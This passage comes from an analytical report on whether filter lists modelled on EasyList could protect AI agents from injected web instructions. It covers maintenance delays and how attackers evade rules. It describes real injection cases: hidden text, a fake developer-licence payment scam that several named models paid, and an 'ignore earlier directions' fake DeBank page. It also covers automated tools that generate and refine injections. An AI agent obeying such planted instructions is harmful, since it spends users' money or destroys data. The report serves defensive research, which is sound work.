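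Google's sweep has most of the same gaps because it used the same archive and also started from popular phrases. It found that detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. It also describes most attempts as unsophisticated and found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. The increase is a reason to repeat the measurement, but it is too little evidence to show how fast a list would have to grow.

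### Injections found by security companies

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, draws on the company's own monitoring rather than a public archive. Visible plain text was the most common way of delivering an injection, at 37.8%. In Khodayari and colleagues' study, only about 5% of the instances in HTML elements were visible. The company's customers may visit different sites, and the two groups may define visibility differently, but this is hard to check because Unit 42 publishes percentages without page counts. Until the difference is explained, it would be unwise to assume that rules against invisible text will remove nearly nine in ten injections.

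The purposes differ too. The most common in Unit 42's data was irrelevant output (28.6%), which fits the pranks in other studies. Attempts to destroy data came next at 14.2%, and another 9.5% tried to get harmful content past an AI moderator. Unit 42 classes 85.2% of the methods of persuasion as social engineering, a broad category that includes claims of special authority and requests disguised as routine compliance checks. A phrase list might catch many of the claims of authority but few of the disguised requests.

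Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for constructing and hiding injections. One page, an advertisement for "military glasses", contained 24 injection attempts, all apparently aimed at an AI system that checks advertisements. Its author had labelled the methods in the code, beginning with zero-size text. Other copies used invisible characters inside words, letters from other alphabets, several languages, or scripts that decoded the message after the page loaded. Common Crawl would miss the decoded text because it does not run scripts.

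This redundancy makes the page easier to detect but harder to clean, because a list that blocks whole pages needs to recognise only one of the 24 copies, while a filter that deletes individual passages has to find them all. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad checker.

Unit 42 also found several attempts to make agents spend money. One sought a $5,000 payment through PayPal, and another used a page's metadata to direct agents to a Stripe donation link. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes similar PayPal and Stripe cases found by the security company Forcepoint, along with a widely distributed text that may have been a test for vulnerable systems. A phrase list would work well against such a text, because its author needs to place the same wording in many locations. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect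 Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August. These tools could either spread common templates or make them easier to vary.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, gives the most detailed account of a payment scam. Zscaler found a site that posed as documentation for the Python package "requests-secure-v2". The site used hidden text and structured data to tell agents that buying a $3 developer licence would clear an error, and to give them a payment link. It also offered cryptocurrency as a payment option and then displayed a fake licence key.

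An agent looking for help with a programming error could easily take this for part of its job. Zscaler tested 26 models in a closed environment, using an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is about 15% of the models, compared with 1.6% of runs in the summary test. The two figures measure different things, but the gap makes sense if a request that fits the task is more convincing than a demand for random numbers. The wallet named on the site had received payments, but they were larger than the scam requested, so they don't show that any agent had fallen for it.

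Zscaler also found a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text did use the familiar instruction to ignore earlier directions, followed by an instruction to rank the site as the official one. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler supplied the real DeBank site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it saw it alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw the fake alone. A trusted reference can therefore protect an agent when nobody has written a rule for the attack.

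List editors could trace the payment scam through a single account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The account had ten repositories that linked to ten similar websites, and Zscaler listed all ten sites. Unit 42 had already reported one of them, runners-daily-blog.com, in March because it tried to make agents buy running shoes. A blocklist based on that report would have blocked this site four months before Zscaler's publication. To block the other nine, an editor would have needed to find the shared account or inspect each site separately.

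## How a filter list is maintained: reports, editors and updates

A rule helps only after somebody has found the content it should match. For the fake developer licences, that took an investigation by a security company. EasyList depends mostly on reports from its users. Its public records suggest that, at least for false positives, errors go unnoticed for much longer than editors take to fix them.

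### Someone reports an advertisement

When an advertisement gets past their blocker, people can report it by email, on EasyList's forum or on GitHub, where the editors keep the list. The editors prefer a description of the problem to a finished rule, because they have to look at the website anyway.

Alrizah and colleagues collected the forum's reports from November 2009 to December 2018. Of the 23,240 threads, 17,968 were about misses and 5,272 were about false positives. The forum received about seven new threads a day, and the list had 27 editors over the whole period.

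Of the threads about misses, 29% received no reply. The researchers could link only 3,700 of them (21%) to a particular correction, and they classed another 3,750 as rejected or mistaken. Nearly 63% of the rejected reports lacked necessary details or came from people who never answered the editors' questions. About 8% came from people whose computers had adware that was inserting the advertisements.

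Alrizah and colleagues had no data on how long an advertisement stays visible before the first complaint. Hashmi, Ikram and Kaafar (2019) provide a partial answer in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Online Ad-Blocking Blacklists*. They used archived copies of popular websites from 2009 to 2017 to find when each advertising or tracking domain first appeared, then compared that date with when each of 15 lists added it. Most of the lists contained some domains before they appeared on the sites studied, presumably because someone had already found them elsewhere. It therefore seems that one report of an advertising company's domain can protect sites that nobody has complained about. The archived copies were about three months apart, so the study could not measure the delay in days.

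### An editor writes the rule

*Blocked or Broken* (Smith, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an ordinary entry from EasyList's history. An editor found the ad server sfzover.com on the site tinyzonetv.to and added the rule `||sfzover.com^`, which blocks requests to that domain from any website. Editors usually then reload the page to check that the ad is gone and the site still works, and publish the change.

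Alrizah and colleagues give the average time from report to correction as 6.05 days for misses and 2.09 days for false positives. These averages give equal weight to seven groups of reporters, although some groups sent far more reports than others. Weighting the groups by their number of reports gives about 4.5 days for misses and 2.5 days for false positives.

| Reporter | Reports of misses | Mean days to correction | Reports of false positives | Mean days to correction |
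|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 853 | 1.80 | 530 | 2.37 |
| New member | 307 | 9.31 | 371 | 3.94 |
| Senior member | 749 | 6.42 | 160 | 2.31 |
| Developer of ad-blocking software | 99 | 16.30 | 83 | 1.80 |
| Editor of another list | 603 | 2.65 | 105 | 1.65 |
| Veteran contributor | 751 | 5.34 | 255 | 1.95 |
| EasyList editor | 338 | 0.52 | 80 | 0.58 |

Problems reported by editors themselves took about half a day to correct on average, probably because an editor who notices a problem can also fix it. Misses reported by developers took more than two weeks, perhaps because developers report the harder cases. Times varied a lot within each group, which suggests that most corrections took less than the average and a few took several weeks. These figures cover only reports that led to a confirmed correction.

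Few people maintain the filter list. Snyder and colleagues found that the five most active contributors made 76.87% of the 93,858 recorded changes, although the forum had more than 6,000 members. According to Digiday's *Just four dudes*, only four people were authorised to change the rules.

The pace has probably risen since then. *Understanding Regional Filter Lists* (Böttger, Demir and colleagues, 2025) counted 38,505 changes to EasyList's repository between April 2023 and April 2024, or more than 100 a day. Some of these changes may have been to other lists, since the repository also holds lists that block cookie notices and social media buttons. Lists for particular countries and languages had 18 contributors on average, but the Bulgarian one had only two.

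### The rule breaks a website

An editor can check a new rule on the reported site, but not on the rest of the web. According to Smith and colleagues, a rule limited to one site is fairly safe but leaves the same tracking script running everywhere else, while a general rule stops the script on all sites but may break those whose own code relies on it. The editor learns from users which sites broke, after the rule has reached millions of them.

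A filter rule can break a site because two scripts happen to share a filename. EasyList once disabled part of the catalogue on mealty.ru because the site had a script with the same filename as a popular analytics script, and an editor had to add an exception. Dozens of visitors to Autotrader UK, a car marketplace, complained that they could not see the cars for sale. Digiday reports that EasyList's editors often fix such problems within hours, but this one took nearly a week. One editor preferred that the company change its pages to avoid the rule instead of EasyList adding an exception, which would have meant altering hundreds of thousands of pages.

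A false positive usually goes unreported for much longer than it then takes to correct. Alrizah and colleagues reproduced 570 false positives by applying old versions of EasyList to archived copies of the affected pages. More than half had gone unreported for over a month, and fewer than a quarter were reported in less than four days. The sample includes only errors that someone eventually reported, so false positives overall may last even longer. About two-thirds came from rules that were too broad when the editors wrote them. The other third arose when a site's designers later used a name or address that an existing rule matched.

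Smith and colleagues tried to predict which rules would break pages before those rules reached users. They trained their classifier on EasyList's own history, where editors label whether a change repairs a site or blocks something new. Undoing a repair gave them an example of a rule that breaks a page. They loaded 2,570 pages with and without the relevant change, recorded what the browser did, and calculated 433 features from the recordings. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.88, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen broken page above a randomly chosen working one 88% of the time. That could help an editor decide which sites to check first. But the crawler did not click on anything, so it could miss a fault that appears only when someone submits a form.

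### The update reaches the browser

Each copy of EasyList has an expiry period, after which the blocker checks for a new version. Alrizah and colleagues report that this period was four days, and that Adblock Plus later reduced it to one day for its version. If users' downloads are spread evenly over time, this cut the average wait for an update from two days to half a day. uBlock Origin also gets fixes for high-traffic sites to users sooner by putting them in its own list until EasyList adds them.

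Browsers also limit what a blocker can install. On iPhones and in Safari, the blocker gives the system a set of rules, and the system applies them. Snyder and colleagues found that Apple accepted no more than 50,000 rules. EasyList's network rules took up about 40,000 of these, which left little room for a second list, such as one for Chinese websites. Frequent updates also had a drawback, because the phone had to convert the rules into another format after each one. Converting 40,000 rules took 7.4 seconds on an iPhone X and 11.6 seconds on an older iPhone 6s.

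Google has moved Chrome to a similar arrangement, called Manifest V3. Under the previous version, a blocker's code could examine each request and decide whether to stop it. Now the blocker submits rules and Chrome checks each request against them. Google says this reduces the harm a malicious extension can do. Developers of ad blockers worried about the limits on the number of rules, which *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) gives as 30,000 for one extension and 330,000 across all extensions in a browser.

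The same study measured the effect in November 2024 by running the old and new versions of four popular blockers on 114 websites. The average number of advertisements blocked per site differed by 0.04, well within chance, and the new versions were no worse at blocking trackers. Developers had adapted, in several cases by using a smaller or modified set of rules, and Google had relaxed some of the limits.

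These results are reassuring about up-to-date lists. The study did not measure how quickly new rules arrive, and its main sample excluded sites that take measures against ad blockers, where fast updates probably matter most.

Tech Times' *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (2026) reported that Chrome 150 would remove the last setting that let users keep running the older extensions. Firefox and Brave still support uBlock Origin, according to Windows Central's *Chrome and Edge are breaking uBlock Origin*. Brave also applies the community's lists in the browser itself, as *Agentic AI* (2026) notes, so it does not need an extension for them.

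Manifest V3 would affect only part of a filter for agents. Its limits apply to rules that block network requests, such as requests to advertising companies or known hostile sites. Deleting sentences from a page that has already loaded does not count toward those limits.

### The rule ages

Editors may leave a rule on the list for years. Snyder and colleagues found that half of the rules editors removed had been on EasyList for more than 3.8 years. Editors also add more rules than they remove, so the list grew from about 3,250 rules in November 2009 to more than 73,000 in December 2018. It now has roughly 90,000, judging by the version used in *From Third-Party to First-Party*.

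The two main studies of this growth give very different totals. Snyder and colleagues count 124,615 rules added and 52,146 removed over nine years, while Alrizah and colleagues count 534,020 added and 448,479 removed over much the same period. The net growth is similar, at about 72,000 and 86,000 rules, because Alrizah and colleagues count about 409,000 more additions but also about 396,000 more removals.

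The counts probably differ because the two groups compared versions of the list at different intervals. Snyder and colleagues compared one day's list with the next, so if an editor added a rule in the morning and reworded it in the afternoon, they would count one addition. Alrizah and colleagues compared successive versions, of which there were about 17 a day, so they would count three changes: the original rule's addition, its removal and the addition of the reworded rule. The groups also decided differently which files and changes belonged to EasyList, which may account for some of the gap. The larger count is probably closer to the work editors did, and the smaller one to the changes a user's blocker received.

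Most of that work produces rules that are rarely used. During a 74-day crawl in 2018, Snyder and colleagues saw editors add an average of 29.8 network and exception rules a day. Only 9.45% of these new rules matched anything, about the same as the 9.84% for all such rules. However, the old rules that matched were used 6.14 times a day on average, and the new ones 0.65 times. Böttger and colleagues found a similar pattern in regional lists, where 93% of the rules went unused in a crawl of 1.8 million pages.

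An unused rule may still be useful. Snyder and colleagues visited 10,000 sites without logging in and opened at most a few pages on each, so they would have counted a rule as unused if it applied only to a small forum that its members visit every day. Still, their results help explain why blockers could shrink their lists for Manifest V3 with so little loss.

Maintainers can also give up on a site. WinFuture's *Eklige Anti-Nutzer-Seite* (2026) reported that the team behind uBlock Origin's own lists stopped adapting its rules for Facebook in August 2026 because the effort had become too great. AfterDawn's *uBlock Origin gives up* (2026) explains that Facebook serves advertisements from its own servers and changes them whenever a major blocker starts detecting them. Brinkmann's *uBlock Origin gives up on playing whac-a-mole with Facebook ads* (2026) describes a contest between a small team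 and Meta's billions. Most injected instructions also come from the same server as the page around them, but few of the people who place them have anything like Meta's resources.

### Who notices an injected instruction

A forum for reporting injected instructions would probably receive few reports. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to people, and even a visible one may be on a page that only the agent opens. A user might notice an unexpected payment, but Wang and colleagues found in tests that an agent can follow a malicious advertisement and still finish its task, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

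Most injections have been found by researchers and companies that search for them, such as Google, Unit 42 and Zscaler. Their searches do not depend on a user seeing the injection, but the findings can take months to reach the public. Google published a sweep in April 2026 that included data from November 2025. About a third of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in HTML elements disappeared within three months.

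A company that maintains its own filter could add a rule on the day it finds an injection, so publication dates exaggerate its delay. Publication dates matter more for a shared list whose editors learn about attacks from other people's reports. For example, the June 2026 version of PixieBrix's extension could not include any rule based on the scam sites that Zscaler reported in July, although its general rules against hidden text might have caught some of the scam.

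Agents could also file reports themselves. In Khodayari and colleagues' summary test, the two closed models pointed out the injection in about a quarter of runs. EasyList's editors rejected many reports because details were missing, but an automatic report could include the page's address, the exact text and the time. However, an agent can report only the instructions it recognises as injections, and the most dangerous are those it mistakes for part of its task. A list built from such reports would contain many attempts that the reporting model already resists. It might still help weaker models, which pointed out injections in less than 5% of runs.

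The agent's developer can also look for attacks in the records of what each agent did. If many agents open the same page and then make a purchase that their users did not request, the developer can examine the page without knowing any suspicious phrase in advance. The developer can detect an attack this way only after it has harmed someone or come close to it, and must keep records of what users' agents read, which may include private messages.

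### Testing and delivering a rule against text

An editor can usually confirm a reported advertisement by opening the page, but checking an injected instruction requires reading the page's source, perhaps in several formats, and deciding whether the passage addresses an agent or only discusses such attacks. Outside HTTP headers, about 70% of the phrase matches in Khodayari and colleagues' Common Crawl sample were harmless, so much of an editor's work would be rejecting such matches.

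Phrase rules are easier to test than rules that block scripts. Whether a site breaks without a particular script depends on what happens when the page runs, which is why Smith and colleagues needed a specially modified browser. An editor could run a proposed phrase rule over a large archive of pages, read a sample of the matches and narrow the rule before any user installs it.

Errors that get past this test may last longer than EasyList's because users are less likely to notice them. Visitors contacted Autotrader because the cars had vanished from the screen. When an agent's filter deletes a paragraph from an article, the agent gives a less complete answer, and the user has no reason to suspect the filter. More than half of EasyList's reproduced false positives went unreported for over a month, even though many affected things people could see. A filter for agents would need to log what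 it deletes, and someone would have to review the log.

New rules for a prompt-injection filter could reach users faster than new rules for an ad blocker. If the agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer can install a rule there for all users at once. The developer can also retrain the model or change its standing instructions, and EasyList's editors have no equivalent options. Updates would be slower for an extension like PixieBrix's, whose rules change only with a new release.

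### Whether automated monitoring could beat a forum

If users cannot report injections, a list might do better without relying on user reports. EasyList's experience gives this some support. Some advertising networks generate new server names at random, and EasyList's editors and the developers of Adblock Plus ran scripts that watched certain websites for the changes. Alrizah and colleagues studied the traffic of 6,903 ad-server domains. The traffic of 52% of them disappeared within days of EasyList adding them, and editors had blocked 84% of this group on the day their traffic began. By comparison, an ad that the list misses takes several days on average to block when a person reports it.

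The scripts worked because they visited sites that already used a particular network and picked up its latest address. When a site changed the labels on its advertisements, EasyList could not track the change automatically, and replacing the old rule took 10.3 days on average. Automated monitoring of injections should likewise work best when attackers reuse something. A script could watch an account that has already produced several scam sites and add the next site within hours. It could also search each new crawl for known templates. Neither method would find a new request that an unknown attacker has written to fit an agent's task.

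A broader search would need a detector that can classify unfamiliar text, and injections are so rare that even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed an injection on about one page in 124,000. A detector that caught every injection but also flagged one harmless page in a thousand would raise about 124 false alarms for each real injection, or 1.2 million over a crawl the size of theirs. By comparison, EasyList's forum received 23,240 threads in nine years. Grouping identical passages would cut the work considerably, and a second model could discard the obvious mistakes, much as Gemini did in Google's sweep. People would still have to settle the doubtful cases, so monitoring would reduce the need for volunteers to find injections more than the need for editors to judge them.

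An automated search also covers only the pages it can open, whereas EasyList's users report advertisements from wherever they browse, including sites that require a login. A crawler cannot read a user's email or a company's internal documents, but an agent may read both, and an attacker can put an instruction in either by sending a message or sharing a file. Only the agent could report such an instruction, and a useful report would have to send some of the user's private text to the list's maintainers.

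## How advertisers and attackers get around a rule

EasyList is public, so an advertising company can see which rule blocks its files and change whatever the rule matches. A few companies do this constantly, but many don't seem to respond at all. Someone who plants instructions for agents could also change whatever a filter matches, often with less work, because they could reword a sentence instead of moving an advertising server.

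### Changing the address

Snyder and colleagues looked for evasion during their 2018 crawl of 10,000 sites. They took the rules that editors added during the crawl and kept for at least 14 days, identified the files those rules blocked, and checked whether the same files appeared at other addresses. They matched files by hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, and ignored files under 50 kilobytes because unrelated sites often use identical logos and other small images.

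| Change | Times observed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New domain | 1,612 | A script moved from c.betrad.com to c.evidon.com |
| Image size removed from the address | 176 | An advertiser dropped the "160x600" that a rule matched |
| Move to the site's own domain | 84 | CNN served a file from cdn.cnn.com instead of ssl.cdn.turner.com |
| Advertising keyword removed | 73 | Etherscan moved a banner from a folder called "ad" to one called "gen" |

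Some of these changes may not have been evasion. The most common move (499 cases) was from one of Google's advertising domains to google.com, and Google may have had other reasons for it. The next most common, from cs03.etcodes.com to cs03.et-cod.com (185 cases), is harder to explain innocently. The method also misses some evasion, because changing one character of a file gives it a new hash.

Some advertising networks change domains on a much larger scale. Alrizah and colleagues report that EasyList's editors added 8,541 domains for one network, PopAds, from September 2016 to the end of their study in January 2019. The editors added about ten a day and removed only 38 in total. Propellerads had the second most additions, with 910. The PopAds figure is somewhat uncertain, because the same paper says that seven networks together accounted for about 20% of the 15,500 ad-server domains then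 on the list. If all the PopAds domains were still listed, they alone would make up more than half.

Ad networks can also keep the domain and change other features. Alrizah and colleagues found 644 websites that had changed the path of an advertisement's address (the part after the domain) and 311 that had changed the labels on the advertisement's HTML. Clients of one network, Yavli, made up about 48% of the first group and 88% of the second. A network can handle evasion for all its clients, so a site owner doesn't need to know how filter rules work. Tools that automatically reword injected instructions would likewise handle evasion for scammers with little technical skill.

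### Moving to the site's own server

The 84 moves to a site's own domain in 2018 were an early sign of a larger change. *From Third-Party to First-Party* found that more than 54% of the sites it analysed in 2025 used some form of first-party or server-side tracking. With server-side tracking, the visitor's browser sends data to the website, whose server passes it on to the tracking company. The browser may never contact the company, so a rule against the company's domain may have nothing to match. The paper describes current filter lists as largely ineffective against such tracking.

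*SST-Guard* (2026) reports a much better result for one product, server-side Google Analytics. EasyPrivacy, a companion to EasyList that targets tracking, blocked 93.5% of the 40,199 requests the paper identified. Most sites had kept Google's default settings, and about 72% of the domains still used the default path, `/g/collect`. Another rule, `?v=2&tid=G-$~third-party`, matches parameters that Google's software puts in the address. The tilde reverses the third-party condition, so the rule applies only to requests that stay within the site's own domain.

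EasyPrivacy blocked nothing on 166 domains (2.6%), where the operators had customised or encoded the addresses. The two studies are compatible, because one covers tracking by many companies and the other covers a single popular product with recognisable defaults. Together they suggest that a list can block unwanted material served from a site's own server as long as most operators leave the defaults unchanged.

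Most of the injections found on the public web are also copies, so ten templates cover nearly three-quarters of them. But an injection is easier to change than a tracking server, which takes some technical work to customise. Anyone can reword a copied injection in a minute, though few have had a reason to, because few agents use a list of blocked phrases.

### Exploiting exceptions

A site can also get an advertisement through by making its address match an exception rule. EasyList once contained the exception `@@||redtube.com*/adframe.js`, meant to allow one file on one site. The asterisk stands for any characters, so the rule also matched longer domain names that began the same way. jpost.com loaded advertisements from `redtube.com.umamdmo.com`, a subdomain of the unrelated `umamdmo.com`, with "/adframe.js" at the end of the address. The editors added the exception in January 2014, and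 nobody discovered the abuse until November 2016.

Even a carefully written exception can become unsafe if the domain changes hands. EasyList's editors added an exception for shackvideo.com in November 2010. The domain's registration ended in May 2016, and a website then used the name to serve ads. The editors deleted the exception in January 2017. According to Alrizah and colleagues, editors removed dead exceptions every two or three months.

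An allow-list for agents would have the same weakness, with worse consequences. If a trusted domain expires, anyone who registers it can publish instructions there, and every agent using the list will read them. The maintainers would need to check for changes of ownership as well as complaints.

Some sites avoid blocking by giving advertisements and legitimate content the same labels, so that a rule that blocks the advertisements also removes the content. An attacker could likewise put an instruction in the same paragraph as a product's price. A filter that deletes whole elements would then have to remove the price or leave the instruction in place.

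### When the blocker misreads the page

A correct rule has no effect if the blocker applies it to the wrong part of the page. Ukani and colleagues found this problem with local frames, which have no web address of their own. A script typically creates an empty frame, labelled `about:blank`, and then fills it with content. Under the HTML standard, the frame inherits the origin of the page that created it. Some blockers got the origin wrong and so applied the wrong site's rules, while others didn't apply certain kinds of rule in local frames at all.

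The researchers tested tools from six organisations and found 19 vulnerabilities, with at least one in each. AdGuard, for example, treated a local frame inside an advertiser's frame as part of the main site, so an advertiser could avoid element rules written for its own domain. uBlock Origin Lite, the version of uBlock Origin built for Chrome's newer extension system, did not hide advertisements in local frames.

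They also crawled 21,965 sites and found that 14.3% made requests from local frames that popular lists say to block. Most of the tools would have blocked those requests, since only Brave's browser for iPhones let them through. The other failures involved hiding elements, running scripts or counting what the tool had blocked. The researchers also can't tell whether any site intended to evade blockers. An advertising trade body recommended such frames in 2008 because some ads need access to the surrounding page to expand or move.

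The software's developers have to change the program to fix a fault like this, because list editors can't fix it by adding a rule. After the researchers' report, the change took DuckDuckGo 26 days, AdGuard 48, Brave 101 and Apple 226. The maintainer of uBlock Origin Lite decided not to fix the hiding problem unless users complained, because a fix might slow the extension down.

A filter for agents must therefore read exactly what the agent reads, which is hard to ensure. The filter might check a page when it loads, while the agent reads it a few seconds later, after a script has added more text. It might check only the main page when the agent also receives the contents of its frames. Or it might clean the page in the browser while the agent downloads the original file with another program.

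Khodayari and colleagues found injections in several places that a filter's author could overlook. They found 284 in files that describe a whole site, such as `sitemap.xml`, which lists its pages for search engines. Others were in the text descriptions of images or in nonstandard HTML tags, such as `<z>`. Some were in the metadata that messaging and social media services use to build link previews. An agent that reads a preview in a chat could receive the instruction without opening the page, and a filter that runs only on opened pages wouldn't check it.

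One solution is to filter the final text just before the model receives it. The filter and the model would then receive the same text, but the filter could no longer tell which words had been invisible on the page. An agent's developer could solve this by having a single program extract the text, mark the hidden passages and apply the rules before passing on the result. The maker of a separate browser extension couldn't do this, because it doesn't control how each agent reads a page. Agents that work from screenshots would also need a check on text within images.

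### How long rules keep working

The best evidence that rules last comes from a daily crawl in 2017. For *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers* (2019), Drazner, Jonker and colleagues saved copies of the 5,000 most popular websites for 120 days. They checked whether each rule that matched something on a site still matched on later days, then grouped the results by the rule's age.

EasyList's rules lost about 0.13% of their effect per day, or roughly 10% over the first 75 days. With exception rules included, the loss was about 15%. After that the decline seemed to stop, but this may be an artefact. EasyList added a large batch of rules on day 45 of the experiment, so the researchers could follow those rules for only 75 days. The figures for older rules come from a different and much smaller set.

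A rule can also stop matching for reasons other than evasion, such as the site changing its advertising company or removing the advertisement. The 10% loss is therefore probably an overestimate of how much advertisers evaded these rules.

Snyder and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. If advertisers generally evaded new rules, the number of blocked requests would rise when editors added a rule, then fall back as advertisers moved their files to new addresses. The researchers found nearly 2,000 such moves, but no general return to the earlier level.

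Alrizah and colleagues found that 52% of ad-server domains lost their traffic within three days of being listed on EasyList. The ad networks had probably abandoned these domains and moved to new ones, or had used them only for people with ad blockers. Blocking alone is unlikely to explain the loss, because Adblock Plus, the most popular extension for Firefox, had only 9% of the browser's users in 2018. A domain that served everyone would have kept most of its visitors.

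The researchers then compared traffic before and after listing for 1,400 domains and found a statistically significant change in only 61%. The other 39% may not have evaded the list. If only a small share of a domain's visitors used a blocker, ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide their loss.

Together, the studies suggest that most advertisers don't change an address after it is blocked, but a minority change theirs all the time. EasyList does well on average partly because so many advertisers don't adapt. A list aimed only at the networks that adapt would do much worse.

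Drazner and colleagues also tested Nano Defender, a less popular list that targeted anti-adblock scripts, and found no clear decline in its rules. They suggest that websites were not tracking it. The evidence is thin because they had little data on rules more than 45 days old, and the two lists match different kinds of material. But if opponents respond mainly to popular lists, early tests of a filter for agents will be too optimistic, because hardly anyone has a reason to evade a new filter with few users.

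### The cost of a new variant

An advertising network that wants a new domain has to register it, set up the server and get the websites that carry its ads to use the new address. The last step reveals it to the scripts that EasyList's community uses to monitor those websites.

An attacker who injects instructions has no such clients to keep informed and no service to keep running. The new wording can appear on a single page with no connection to the old wording. It must still work on the agent, though, and finding wording that does used to take patience and some skill.

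*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates that work to test the security of agents. The system first has the target agent carry out an ordinary task on a private set of test websites. It uses a record of that task to identify places where a stranger could post text that the agent would read. It then writes an instruction, tests it on the agent and uses the results to revise any attempt that fails.

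The researchers tested ten harmful goals, such as deleting a user's account or obtaining a password, on four web applications. They used three language models and two agent programs, and made five attempts with each combination they tested. In 44 of the 100 attempts, the agent completed the harmful action. Three of these attacks started in one application and caused harm in another. A representative successful run took just under 15 minutes, and setting up and resetting the test websites took more than a third of that time.

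They also compared their system's tailored instructions with a fixed template from an earlier benchmark, running each ten times on three applications. The tailored instructions succeeded in 86.7% of runs and the template in 20%. The comparison favours the new system because the researchers chose goals for which it had already found a working attack. The agents also had no dedicated defences, and two of the three models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old, so success rates against current agents could be much lower.

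For a filter list, the time an attack takes matters more than its success rate. Even if a better-defended agent required a hundred times as many attempts, an attacker could run many of them at once. Syros and colleagues did not test a phrase list, but an attacker who can download one can check each new wording against it before using it. List editors could use the same kind of system to find weaknesses first, although their rules would then cover only the wordings it produced.

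Some parts of an attack are harder to change than its wording. A scammer who wants money needs a working payment link or account, and someone who wants stolen data needs somewhere to receive it. In the fake developer licence case, ten sites shared one GitHub account. Rules against such destinations would last longer than rules against phrases, much as rules against an advertising company's domain do. Such rules wouldn't help when the attacker only wants the agent to delete something or recommend a product.

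### How much of an attack a rule can cover

The update delay limits how much a list can block, even if every rule is perfect. If an item of unwanted content stays in use for L days and a working rule reaches users D days after the item first appears, the list covers at most 1 − D/L of the item's life, and none of it if D is at least L.

EasyList took an average of 6.05 days to correct a reported miss, and under the old four-day expiry, the update took another two days on average to reach users. This gives a D of about eight days, not counting the time before the first report. The table shows the maximum coverage for this delay and three others.

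| Update delay | In use for 2 days | In use for 14 days | In use for 60 days | In use for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 93% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 8 days | None | 43% | 87% | 98% |
| 30 days | None | None | 50% | 92% |
| 120 days | None | None | None | 67% |

Speed matters most for short campaigns. Cutting the delay from eight days to one adds 50 percentage points of coverage for a campaign that lasts two weeks, but only about two for one that lasts a year. Delays of about 120 days can happen. Zscaler described one scam site about four months after Unit 42 had reported it, and a list that relied on Zscaler's publication would have covered none of a 60-day campaign.

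In these figures, every day of an item's life counts equally. If most agents encounter a scam on its first day, when links to it are spreading, a rule that arrives on day eight prevents much less harm than one would infer from the table.

Using an average delay can also make a list look worse than it is. Suppose half of all rules arrive after one day and half after 15, an average of eight days. For an item that lasts ten days, the fast rules cover 90% of its life and the slow ones cover none, so the average coverage is 45%. Putting the average delay into the formula gives only 20%. EasyList's correction times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 days for misses, so it probably covered more short-lived advertisements than its average delay implies.

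The calculation changes if the opponent watches the list and responds. Suppose a rule takes D days to reach users, and an attacker replaces the blocked instruction R days after that. Each version is in use for D + R days, and the list covers it for only the last R. If D is eight days, an advertiser who takes eight days to respond is blocked half the time. An attacker who posts a new wording within an hour is blocked about 0.5% of the time, however many rules the editors write.

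By these figures, the list has the advantage against widely copied injections. L should then measure how long people use the wording, which can be much longer than any one page stays online. Khodayari and colleagues found their most common template on 2,722 pages. Once a rule matches that template, it covers every later copy from the moment that copy appears, so even a job advertisement that is online for two days would be covered the whole time.

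Individual injections can last a long time too. About two-thirds of those in HTML elements were still in place three months after the crawl that found them. If someone had found these lasting injections promptly, a filter rule that took effect eight days later would have covered at least 91% of the time they were online.

At the other extreme, an attacker writes an instruction for one person's agent and sends it in a single email. The agent may read it within minutes, and the attacker may never reuse the wording. A rule based on that email would come too late to protect its target and would have nothing left to match. One-off wordings made up 40% of Khodayari and colleagues' templates but less than 1% of all instances. Their search did not cover email, so it doesn't show how common such targeted attacks are.

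A list can stop a one-off instruction only with a rule that already exists, such as a general rule against invisible text. That rule has no update delay because nobody needs to have seen the wording before. An attacker who knows about the rule can make the text visible, and in an email that only the agent reads, there may be no reason to hide it.

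## How sites detect a blocker or an agent and respond

Websites can also respond to the type of visitor instead of to a particular filter rule. Many check whether a visitor has an ad blocker, and a few show AI agents a different page from the one people see. The second practice is the greater problem for a filter list, because the list's editors may never see the text that the agent reads.

### How an anti-adblock script works

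An anti-adblock script usually relies on bait, which is harmless content that matches one of EasyList's public rules, so a blocker treats it as an advertisement. *The Ad Wars* (Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian, 2017) gives examples of two kinds. BlockAdBlock, a popular script, adds an empty box with a class name that blockers hide, then measures it. If the height or width is zero, a blocker has hidden the box. Business Insider's script requested a file called `advertising.js` and stored a cookie for 30 days recording whether the file had loaded.

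A bait file can also set a variable that another script checks. On the news site Numerama, `ads.js` set `canRunAds` to true, and if the variable was missing, another script treated the visitor as having a blocker.

The check can't run immediately, because a blocker takes a moment to hide page elements. *Detecting Anti Ad-blockers in the Wild* (Mughees, Qian and Shafiq, 2017) describes a streaming site that waited two seconds before checking. Forbes repeated its check at intervals. *Measuring and Disrupting Anti-Adblockers Using Differential Execution Analysis* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reports that PageFair, a company that sold detection to publishers, used six baits at once.

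Mughees and his co-authors found 686 sites that visibly reacted to ad blockers. Of these, 409 put a polite message in the page, 112 showed a pop-up that visitors could close, and 165 showed a notice that stayed until the visitor disabled the blocker or exempted the site. Zhu and colleagues found subtler reactions. One site replaced the missing banner with an advertisement for its own podcasts, and another only reported the blocker to Google Analytics.

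### How blockers reply

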